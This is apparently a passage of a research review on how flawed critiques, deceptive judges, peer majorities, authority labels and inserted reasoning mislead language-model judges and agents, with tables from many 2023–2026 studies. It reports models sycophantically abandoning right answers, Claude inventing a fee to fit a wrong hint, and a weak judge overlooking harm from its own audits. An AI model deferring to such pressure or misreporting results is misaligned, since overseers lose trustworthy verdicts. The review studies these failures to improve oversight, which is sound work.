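*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to deliberately misleading feedback. Some critics only expressed doubt, some invented studies and statistics, and some quoted real web pages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Models often gave up right answers after one round, even though they were told to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted. Models trained to reason step by step were much better at resisting criticism that offered no evidence, but they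 too were vulnerable to critiques that cited evidence. The web-based test included only questions for which a search had repeatedly found plausible support for a wrong answer, so it overstates the danger on ordinary questions.

### Why the results differ

The favourable and unfavourable studies differ in how the critiques were selected. Jin and colleagues used the answer key to find their "best" critiques, and later trained the strong model only on critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revision. Xie and colleagues used test results to train the critic. By contrast, one of the critics used by Ming and colleagues commented only when the answer was right, so it could only lower accuracy, if it changed it at all.

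A judge in use has no answer key with which to filter critiques, but it may have other evidence. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, built a critic for coding agents in which a second call to the critic model checks each criticism against the visible evidence before the agent sees it. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 65.9 to 73.8 percent. Without the checks it rose only to 68.5 percent. The critic here was strong, and even so a large part of its value depended on screening its criticisms. (The researchers also removed a check on when to close an issue, so screening may not explain the whole difference.)

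Mei and colleagues found that stronger agents gained more from critiques on tasks they had never solved, but also failed more often on tasks they had always solved. They suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily. If so, using a stronger agent may not reduce the risk that a critique leads it to fail.

The effect of a critique also depends on whether the receiver can check it. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model was told that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. Depending on the stage of training, it abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. The message gave no location or reason for the supposed error, so the model had nothing to check. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), by contrast, critiques addressed the reasoning without asserting that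 the answer was wrong, and neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned any right answers. But the test used only 20 right answers per model, so a true rate of 10 percent is still plausible. A critique that gives a reason can also mislead if the receiver can't tell that the evidence is irrelevant, as the web-based critiques of Ming and colleagues show.

Bad critiques do much less harm when a model gets multiple attempts. In the GPQA experiment, critiques written for each answer added 1.5 points with one attempt and 6.6 points with sixteen. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a critique could spoil several attempts without affecting the score, and could help just by making the attempts more varied. The search in *The Critic Can Hurt* had similar protection because it kept its best result. Both experiments used something outside the model, an answer key or a validation score,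 to pick out the good attempt. A judge normally gives only one verdict, so it lacks this protection.

How accurate the critic needs to be depends on how accurate the receiver already is. Let a be the receiver's accuracy alone, g the share of its wrong answers that the critique corrects, and l the share of its right answers that the critique spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)g − al,

which is positive only if g/l > a/(1 − a). A receiver that is right half the time benefits if g is larger than l. One that is right 80 percent of the time needs g to be four times as large as l, and at 90 percent the ratio is nine.

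A weak critic that improves an inaccurate model can easily harm an accurate one. Xie and colleagues simulate a weak critic with rates equivalent to correcting 15 percent of wrong answers (g = 0.15) and losing 30 percent of right ones (l = 0.30). One round of critiques raises a model that starts at 10 percent accuracy to 20.5 percent, but the same rates would lower a model that starts at 80 percent to 59 percent. In practice, the rates vary, since models tend to keep their answers to easy questions. With the trained critic, GPT-4o lost about 15 percent of its right answers on CodeContests but less than 1 percent on the much easier MBPP+.

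Estimating these rates from how often the critic's verdict is right can be misleading. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate the quality of critiques from an earlier benchmark that scored them by verdict alone. Of all the critiques, 26.0 percent had the right verdict but were of low quality, and 14.6 percent had the wrong verdict but were of high quality. That works out to high ratings for 68 percent of the critiques with a right verdict and 78 percent of those with a wrong one. Tang and colleagues therefore score a critique by whether the correction that follows from it is right.

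### When the receiver gives a verdict

Nearly all of the studies above measure how well a model revises an answer or whether a search finds a good candidate, not whether a stronger judge correctly grades answers it didn't write. Ignoring a bad suggestion may be easier for a judge that only has to accept or reject an answer than for a model that has to rewrite it.

The closest direct test is an older paper, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024). It trained some reward models, which are judges that give each answer a numerical score, on 5,000 pairs of answers alone, and others on the same pairs with a critique attached to each answer. The models trained with critiques received the same kind of critique when tested. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the strongest reward model, built on Command R (35 billion parameters), gave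 the better answer a higher score.

| Critiques from | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 33.5 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Command R+ | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 51.3 |

Critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the weakest critic, lowered accuracy on all five tests. On the reasoning test, the error rate rose from about 10 to 25 percent. A reward model built on a less developed 35-billion-parameter base had more room to improve, and the same critiques raised its accuracy on four of the five tests.

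The critic's weakness can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques also lowered the strongest reward model's accuracy on four of the tests, and critiques from the much larger Command R+ lowered its reasoning accuracy about as much as those from LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had already learned to judge from a large amount of preference data, so critiques would add little. A short round of training with long critiques may also have disrupted what it had learned. All of these reward models were far behind the best of their time, and the chat scores were below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

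Elasky and colleagues tested newer judges that work from a prompt. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it and explained why, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic. The judge was always worse at solving the problems than the model that wrote the critiques. This is the reverse of a weak critic advising a strong judge, but the results show what makes a critique useful.

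The critiques helped in three of the five model pairings, raising the judge's macro-F1, an average of its performance on right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections stayed about the same. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the critiques made no significant difference.

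In the two pairings without a gain, the judges also checked solutions less often when they had a critique. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop. Because the critic was about as good as the judge, relying on its opinion did not lower accuracy. Relying on a weaker critic probably would. Even in the successful pairings, the judge ended up within 3 points of the critic's own performance, which helps when the critic is better than the judge but would hurt if it were worse. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and none had a clearly inferior critic.

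A judge's own critique may have a similar effect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that write a critique before their verdict with judges that write it afterwards. It suggests that an inaccurate critique can anchor a less capable judge, and that giving the verdict first would prevent this.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a wrong assessment can also change the verdicts of recent judges that examine an AI agent's work. Researchers gave each judge a prior assessment that contradicted the verdict it had reached alone. A mild version overturned an average of 11 percent of right verdicts, and a confident one attributed to an expert overturned 31 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant to the mild version but still changed 7 percent. The confident version claimed only that the agent had left some unspecified requirements unmet. A natural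 critique from a weaker model would usually be more specific, which would make it easier to refute but perhaps also more convincing. None of these experiments tests such critiques on a strong current judge.

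## Deference to whoever gave the analysis

A judge may adopt a wrong conclusion because of who holds it. The expert label in *Grounded but Not Immune* may have had this effect, but it came with more confident wording, so the experiment can't show how much the label contributed. Removing names and roles from the analysis could reduce the harm, but only if the judge is influenced by the source and not just the content.

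### Users and other models

Research on this problem began with deference to users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) documented models changing their answers to match what a user seemed to believe. Researchers often blame training on human feedback, which can reward a model for agreeing. That explanation doesn't automatically apply to an upstream model, because the judge was not trained on feedback from that model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from conformity, in which other models agree on an answer without interacting with the model under test.

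Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, come close to a direct comparison. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. They then either sent the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from the user, or showed the model both answers side by side and asked it to pick the more accurate one. Models gave up 45 percent of their correct answers in conversation and 31 percent in the side-by-side test. GPT-4o-mini, the main judge in the hand-off experiments, gave up fewer in conversation (27 percent) than side by side (36 percent).

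The difference may be due as much to the order of presentation as to the user. In conversation, the challenge came last, after the model had committed to an answer. The message also only asked the model to assess the reasoning, without presenting it as the user's own opinion.

Phrasing had a much larger effect. When the follow-up was "The answer should be C", models gave up 75.7 percent of their right answers. They gave up only 16.4 percent when the message asked them to assess the same answer alongside their earlier analysis. Neither message contained an argument, but the first reads almost like an instruction, so the models may have been obeying it rather than changing their assessment.

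In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models identical answers labelled as the model's own, as another assistant's, or with no author. On a seven-point scale, models rated answers labelled as their own about 0.1 points higher on average than those labelled as another assistant's. The label had no effect on whether models corrected wrong answers, but the first test was too easy to reveal one, because all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

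A second test used 60 public reasoning questions on which the models did make mistakes. In the main group of 18 model versions, accuracy after a wrong suggestion differed by 0.1 points between the two labels, with a 95 percent interval from −1.3 to +1.5. On questions like these, telling a judge that a wrong answer came from another model seems to protect it little.

### Following a majority

Pipelines often collect several opinions before the judge decides. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how agreement among peers affects four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, saw bare answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three gave the right answer and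 the other three each gave a different wrong one.

When their peers were unanimously wrong, the models gave up 62.9 percent of their right answers, 47.3 points more than the 15.6 percent they gave up when peers were mixed. When their peers were unanimously right, the models corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong answers, only 18.8 points more than the 32.7 percent they corrected when peers were mixed. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

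The baseline exaggerates this asymmetry. The mixed peers already favoured the right answer, giving it three votes and each alternative one, so unanimous right peers could add less. Comparing the two unanimous conditions directly reduces the gap from 28 points to 11. The gap disappears for Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted 98.2 percent of right corrections and gave up 95.5 percent of its right answers. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model missed at first were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that could have helped.

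Kim and Khashabi found the opposite in the conversations they ran, where models accepted 66 percent of right challenges and 45 percent of wrong ones. The asymmetry therefore isn't a general rule, although models gave up many right answers in both studies.

Following a majority can also be sensible. Suppose a question has four options, the judge is 90 percent sure of its answer, and each peer is right 60 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options. The judge initially considers its answer 27 times as likely as any one alternative. A peer's vote for an alternative shifts those odds by a factor of 4.5 (0.60/0.133), so after one vote the judge's answer is still 6 times as likely. Three independent votes for the same alternative shift the odds by a factor of 91, which makes that alternative more than 3 times as likely as the judge's answer.

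If the three peers are copies of one weak model that make the same mistake, they provide little more evidence than a single peer, and the judge should keep its answer. A judge given only three matching answers cannot distinguish such copies from independent peers.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten peers often had no more effect than five, and sometimes had less. The number of peers mattered less than how close the wrong answer was to the model's own. Models readily switched to a similar answer but hardly ever to a very different one. A weaker model could therefore mislead a judge with a wrong answer close to the judge's own, even without a majority behind it.

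### When labels matter

In the hand-off experiments, changing the label from "teammate" to "unverified tool" made no measurable difference. Other researchers did find label effects. Qu and colleagues gave one peer a role such as "team leader" or "research director". Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks. They had seven peers give the same wrong answer, and labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or another, or as "safety-aligned" or not. The table shows how often the wrong answer did harm with and without the label.

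| Experiment | Source of the answers | Label added | Harm without → with label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | One draft with reasoning | Teammate | 28 → 27 |
| Gong and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | One draft with reasoning | Unverified tool | 28 → 25 |
| Qu and colleagues | Six peers, mixed answers | Authority role for one peer | 15.6 → 20.6 |
| Qu and colleagues | Six peers, same wrong answer | Authority role for one peer | 62.9 → 65.0 |
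| Soffer and colleagues | Seven peers, same wrong answer | Safety-aligned | 13.3 → 19.6 |
| Soffer and colleagues | Seven peers, same wrong answer | Not safety-aligned | 13.3 → 6.2 |
| Soffer and colleagues | Seven peers, same wrong answer | Model's own group | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Soffer and colleagues | Seven peers, same wrong answer | Another group | 13.3 → 7.6 |

The first four rows give the share of right answers lost. The other rows give the share of trials in which the model dropped its own answer for the peers' wrong one. The levels are therefore not comparable between studies, but the changes within each row are informative.

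These results conflict less than they seem to. Qu and colleagues found that one authority role raised the loss of right answers by at most 5 points. For two of their three judges, Gong and colleagues could rule out differences of more than 5 points between most pairs of labels, but not smaller ones, so they could have missed an effect that small.

Qu and colleagues also report a much larger authority effect. As the number of peers with authority roles rose from one to five, the models' tendency to switch to the answer those peers endorsed rose by about 30 points when the answer was right and about 28 when it was wrong. The roles clearly did not help models pick out the right answer. But the peers with roles always agreed with one another and the rest always opposed them, so each added role also moved a vote to the endorsed answer. Most of the increase may therefore come from the votes rather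 than the roles.

The kind of label is part of the explanation. "Teammate" implies nothing about reliability, while "safety-aligned" suggests that the source is trustworthy. But "unverified tool" barely reduced trust, though it should have had the same effect as a missing safety credential. Even meaningless labels had an effect in the study by Soffer and colleagues. When they told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and its peers to Group Green, it adopted the peers' wrong answer in only 4.2 percent of trials.

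A better explanation may be how much other information the model has. The peers in both conformity studies gave bare answers, whereas the hand-off judges had their own evidence and a draft that included reasoning. When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and the gap in conformity between the model's own group and another group shrank from 9 points to 2.5. This fits the idea that labels matter most when a model has little other information, but none of the three studies varied both the label and the amount of reasoning in the message.

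The task can matter more than any of these labels. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer overturned 22.8 percent of models' right answers to multiple-choice questions, but 71.0 percent when models had to recall a fact without options. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found significant differences for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 on moral dilemmas, which may have no answer to check, depending on whether the prompt named the user, the model itself or another AI as the source.

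The choice of model matters just as much. When the six peers in the study by Qu and colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 percent of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent. The models are similar in size and received the same prompts, and the study does not explain the difference.

### Tone, and who scores the result

A critic can also convey authority through tone. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), an auditor model that did not know the right answer checked whether another model's reasoning supported its conclusion. The auditor gave its criticism either politely or in a stern, authoritative voice, and the other model then revised its answer.

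On questions about cause and effect, the authoritative tone made models change their answers more often in both directions. Across five models, the number of right answers that became wrong rose from 100 to 149, and wrong answers that became right rose from 154 to 188, so the net gain in right answers fell from 54 to 39. The tone hardly affected GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 lost more right answers and gained nothing.

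On grade-school mathematics, the authoritative audits did better. For these problems, Chang and Geng first gave the models a wrong hint from a user. Polite audits then turned 88 right answers into wrong ones, while authoritative audits turned 32. The printed examples differ in content as well as tone. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly worked out that a house would cost \$9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor praised the work but asked whether the hint of 11,403 meant a setup fee was missing. Claude then invented a fee and changed its answer to \$11,403. In the authoritative examples, the auditor instead pointed to contradictions in the reasoning and told the model to set the hint aside.

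The mathematics figures are also inconsistent. The paper's accuracy table implies that authoritative audits added about 124 correct answers across six models, but its count of individual changes shows 46 gains and 32 losses, a net gain of 14. Both figures favour the authoritative audits, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

For the cause-and-effect questions, the apparent value of critiques depended on which model scored the answers. The table shows wrong answers corrected minus right answers lost.

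| Model receiving the critique | Scored by GPT-4o | Scored by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Critiques helped four of the five models when GPT-4o scored the responses, but only one when GPT-5.2 scored the same responses. Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge had failed to detect the harm. That is plausible, but the disagreement alone does not prove which judge is right. GPT-4o was also the default auditor, so it may have been scoring revisions that followed its own criticisms and overlooking errors it had made as the auditor. A team that uses one weak model both to write critiques and to measure their benefit could get a misleadingly good result.

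### Agreement across a network

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) connected seven agents in different patterns and had them assess 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already investigated. In the star pattern, six agents reported to a hub agent, which made the decision. The hub agreed more often with agents running the same model as its own. For example, a GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81 percent of the judgments from GPT-3.5 agents and 69 percent of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were slightly more accurate.

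Copies of a model tend to make the same judgments even when they do not communicate, so this result may not show deference to similar models. The same problem affects a result in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), where agents repeated the previous agent's position 76 percent of the time if both ran the same model and 53 percent if they did not. Measuring influence in either study would require subtracting the agreement that exists before any message arrives.

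Han and colleagues also combined each agent's judgment with its neighbours' through a formula whose weights they chose, so most of their results depend on the formula as much as on the models. Without the formula, a GPT-4o hub that read six reports from other copies of GPT-4o was right on 71 percent of claims, compared with 70 percent for GPT-4o alone.

### Separating deference from anchoring

Deference means following a claim because of who made it or how many made it. Anchoring means staying too close to a conclusion already in view, whoever supplied it. To separate them, an experimenter first keeps the message fixed and varies its source. Let L(m, s) be the share of right answers that the judge loses when it sees message m from source s, and let L₀ be the share it loses with a neutral placeholder. Then

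content effect = L(m, no source) − L₀

source effect = L(m, s) − L(m, no source).

In Gong and colleagues' HotpotQA label test, the content effect for gpt-4o-mini is 27 points and the source effect of the teammate label is about −2 points. For deepseek-v3.2, they are 14 points and zero. Deference to a teammate therefore explains essentially none of the harm to these two judges.

A content effect may come from the judge finding the argument persuasive rather than from anchoring. The second half of the test keeps the source fixed and varies the message. If the experimenter only reverses the conclusion, deferential, anchored and persuaded judges would all tend to follow the new one. The experimenter therefore also needs to present the conclusion without the reasons, and the reasons without the conclusion. An anchored judge should still follow a bare conclusion from a source with no standing,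 while a persuaded judge should need the reasons.

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, agents' positions drifted by 0.097 on the paper's scale when they received the full message. The drift fell to 0.021 without the reasons, and to 0.067 with the reasons but without the numerical position. The reasons evidently had more influence than the number, although the reasons could still express a conclusion in words.

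A navigation test by Satla and Nagaraj also suggests that content can mislead without a prestigious source. Models had to reach the highest reward on 96 maps, and some prompts included a route to a lower reward without any claim about its quality. Although the models could see every path and reward, the bad route reduced Command A's successes from 136 to 100 out of 192 attempts and GPT-4.1-mini's from 153 to 127. On maps where the bad route's first step differed from a good route's, success fell by 45 points for Command A and 34 for GPT-4.1-mini. Where the two routes shared their first steps, success rose by 7 points for both models. The source was the same for both groups, but the maps were different.

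Testing the effect of a majority requires another control, because six peers who give the same answer also put it in the prompt six times. Comparing six peers with one peer who repeats the answer six times would separate the effect of the number of peers from the effect of repetition. Neither Qu and colleagues nor Soffer and colleagues included that comparison.

Changing the label also doesn't show whether the judge defers to the draft because it appears in the user's message. Gong and colleagues generally used no system prompt, so the draft was in the user's message whatever its label. A judge that trusts anything a user supplies would behave the same way under all of their labels. Placing the same draft in a tool's output would test this.

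The labels in these experiments carried no real information about accuracy, so a judge could gain nothing by following them. A true label could be useful, such as one showing how often the upstream model and the judge are each right on similar questions. The closest label in the hand-off experiments was "unverified tool", which included no track record.

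## Which parts of a flawed analysis mislead

In the hand-off experiments, the harm came from the draft's content, not from the label on its source. That content can include a stated conclusion, the steps that lead to it, and irrelevant detail. Several studies have varied these parts separately. Most of them tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on answering questions rather than grading answers.

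### The stated conclusion

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave small models grade-school math problems from GSM8K, each with a worked solution, and asked for the answer. The solution's steps were either right or corrupted, for example by swapping plus and minus or raising a number by one. Its last line gave either the right answer or a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of right answers and, in brackets, the percentage that repeated the wrong last line.

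| Model | Right steps, right last line | Corrupted steps, right last line | Right steps, wrong last line | Corrupted steps, wrong last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 100 | 95 | 40 (56) | 2 (95) |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 99 | 35 (65) | 5 (92) |

A wrong last line lowered the judge's accuracy by at least 60 points when the steps were right, while corrupting the steps lowered it by at most 5 points when the last line was right. The steps mattered more when the last line was wrong. In that case, accuracy was 35 to 40 percent with right steps and 2 to 5 percent with corrupted ones.

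The smaller model, Qwen 2.5-3B, could use the steps without the last line. In a related test with 200 questions, it answered 58 percent correctly when Garcia deleted that line, compared with 6 percent when it was given only the question. When the last line emphatically stated a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 87 percent of the time.

The set-up probably exaggerates the effect. Qwen3-8B got at most 1 percent of the questions right without a worked solution, although it solved 94 percent of GSM8K problems in Tu and colleagues' experiments. It apparently had to answer immediately, so it couldn't check the solution by working through the problem.

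The share of wrong last lines that Qwen 2.5 models followed fell as the models got larger, from 59 percent at 7 billion parameters to 6 percent at 14 billion and 1 percent at 32 billion. Factors other than size also matter, because two other 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, followed 30 and 48 percent. Training on a stronger model's reasoning didn't help in the one case tested, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that followed 98 percent.

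The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59 percent of cases when it was on the last line, and in 2 percent when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. A header is less clearly part of the solution, though, so position may not explain all of the difference.

These results are a problem for studies that corrupt reasoning to find out which steps a model depends on. Corrupting the first or middle third of a GSM8K solution did not change Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy, while corrupting the last third lowered it from 97 to 21 percent. The last third included the answer, so this drop does not show that only the final steps matter. Once Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle lowered it by slightly more, about 6. On 60 problems whose solutions did not restate the answer at the end, the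 pattern reversed, and corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80 to 3 percent.

A test that plants errors in the steps but leaves the right answer visible can make a judge look robust when it is only copying the final answer. If researchers change the steps and the conclusion together, they can't tell which change misled the judge. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by making minimal edits to the conclusion. Garcia recommends checking how well the model does with the question alone, recording where the answer appears, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end of the analysis separately.

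### Misleading steps in a model's own reasoning

Another way to study the steps is to insert text into a model's reasoning and let the model continue as if it had written that text itself. Li and Goyal (2025) did this in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* with 15 open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For questions that a model could solve, they cut off its reasoning at one of five points, from the start to 80 percent of the way through, and inserted the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question. The model counted as recovered if it still reached the right answer.

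On mathematics questions that every model had reliably solved alone, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average. How well a model solved problems alone did not predict how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6 percent, but recovered only 33.4 percent of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 percent and recovered 98.4 percent of the time. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.2 across all 15 models and about −0.4 for the 14 models with coding results. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

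The inserted text was off topic, so this test doesn't show how the models would respond to a plausible error about the right question. Many of the failures seem to come from losing track of the question. Insertions did the most damage at the start, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal kept each model's own first paragraph, 13 of the 15 models recovered more than 83.5 percent of the time.

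Small models with similar benchmark scores recovered at different rates depending on how they were trained. Those trained only on AM-Thinking's correct solutions recovered less often than those trained on correct solutions from two other teachers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer by any route, then raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest that it teaches models what to do when their reasoning goes wrong, but they did not test this.

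*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a test closer to the case of a weaker model's analysis, because the inserted reasoning was about the right question. Five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning attempted the MATH500 competition problems, each continuing from reasoning begun by either the weakest or the strongest of the five. The table shows accuracy in percent.

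| Model that finished the problem | Alone | Reasoning begun by the 1.5B model | Reasoning begun by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 82.6 | 92.2 |
| Llama 8B | 81.0 | 80.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.4 | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 89.8 | 82.8 | 92.4 |

With the weak start, the four stronger models all scored between 80.0 and 82.8 percent, so the models with the largest advantage lost the most. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 7 points. When the same model continued from its own reasoning, it scored 92.4 percent, 9.6 points higher than with the weak start, so continuing from existing text was not the problem in itself.

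The weak model solves 77.8 percent of these problems alone, so the averages include many problems on which its reasoning was probably sound. If the whole 7-point loss fell on the other 22 percent, the strongest model's accuracy on those problems would have fallen by about 32 points. The paper does not report results separately for the two groups, so this is only a rough indication of how harmful starting from flawed reasoning may be.

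A model can recognize bad reasoning and still fail to recover from it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models of 7 to 70 billion parameters whether passages of reasoning helped with a question, then inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning. The larger models recognized nearly all the irrelevant passages when asked, but often failed to recover when those passages were inserted. In the worst case, a model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy.

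The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but its checks covered only details and missed that it was working on the wrong question.

Wrong solutions to the right question were much harder to recognize. Yang, Lee and colleagues took these solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so they are a fair example of a weaker model's natural errors. The stronger models were worse at judging whether such a solution was correct than at solving the question from scratch. But the judging prompt told them not to solve the question, which ruled out the most obvious check.

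The models did better when the researchers added "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted wrong solutions, but their accuracy was still at most about half of what they achieved alone. The inserted solutions included a final answer, so some of the harm may have come from that answer rather than the steps.

A single bad step does much less harm. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that nine open models usually still reached the right answer after a wrong step or a false mathematical fact was added to their reasoning. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones. But irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

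This result is more consistent with the others than it first appears. In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, everything before the altered step was the model's own correct reasoning, and every model had already solved every problem. The models therefore had correct reasoning to return to, unlike a model that starts from several paragraphs of someone else's mistaken reasoning.

Expressions of doubt also seem to help. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, remarks such as "wait" or "let me check" became rarer and accuracy fell. An upstream model that tidies up its reasoning before passing it on may remove these remarks too.

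### Why a model's own text may bind it more than a message

A language model generates text by continuing what is already there. It usually follows a step in its own reasoning with the next step, and a user's message with a reply, which can include a correction. The same mistake may therefore have more influence in the model's own turn than in a user's message.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing identical errors in a user message or in the model's own unfinished response. The measure was

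blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 percent means the error's location makes no difference, and 100 percent means the model never recovers from the error in its own turn. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could mostly correct the error but did not start to do so unprompted.

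Tsui traces the difference to training data. In five common datasets for training ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction. In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of 69 percent on altered GSM8K solutions, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had none.

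That seems to conflict with the experiments in which reasoning models failed to recover from inserted text. The errors Tsui tested were mostly short, though, while the other experiments often inserted long passages that set the direction for everything after them. Training on corrections may help a model fix a mistake without helping it abandon a whole approach.

So experiments with inserted reasoning probably overstate how much upstream analysis affects judges, since that analysis normally arrives in a message. But models don't always read messages critically. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring mistakes as external text, they caught only 4 to 11 percent. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

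A judge can also copy from a message into its own reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did with the incomplete list of primes in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments.

### Irrelevant detail

Researchers have worried about irrelevant detail since at least 2023, when Freda Shi and colleagues published *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Some of the best recent models are hard to distract with clearly irrelevant material, but others are still vulnerable.

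*QMFOL* (2026) tested how adding irrelevant rules to logic problems affects accuracy. With the most rules added, accuracy fell from 98.1 to 96.4 percent for GPT-5.4, from 99.7 to 98.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 85.9 to 76.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate check on Qwen3-32B, making the prompt longer had little effect by itself, so the content of the rules caused most of the drop in accuracy.

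Open models also vary in how well they resist irrelevant information. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules added to a four-step deduction. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss still solved every problem with 128, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64. Neither larger size nor reasoning training consistently made models more resistant.

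Text that resembles the question is much more harmful than unrelated text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 benchmarks after adding random documents, unrelated conversations or invented passages that looked relevant. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 percent with no added text, about 85 percent with a random document or conversation, and 37.4 percent with an invented passage. On AIME mathematics problems, however, invented passages did no more harm than random documents, and the losses of 4 to 6 points amount to only one or two problems.

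The difference between the tasks suggests that passages resembling the question do more than distract. When the question is factual, such a passage can seem to offer evidence for another answer, which makes it more like a wrong draft than like irrelevant detail. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar contrast between wrong and unrelated reference answers.

The largest loss that Lee, Jo and colleagues report, about 80 percent, is also less general than it sounds. It occurred in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the overall score is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest results. That model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2 percent to 0.8 percent, which was enough to pull the average down.

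Irrelevant detail can also make the analysis look unreliable to a grader, as off-topic sentences seemed to do in tests by Tu and colleagues.

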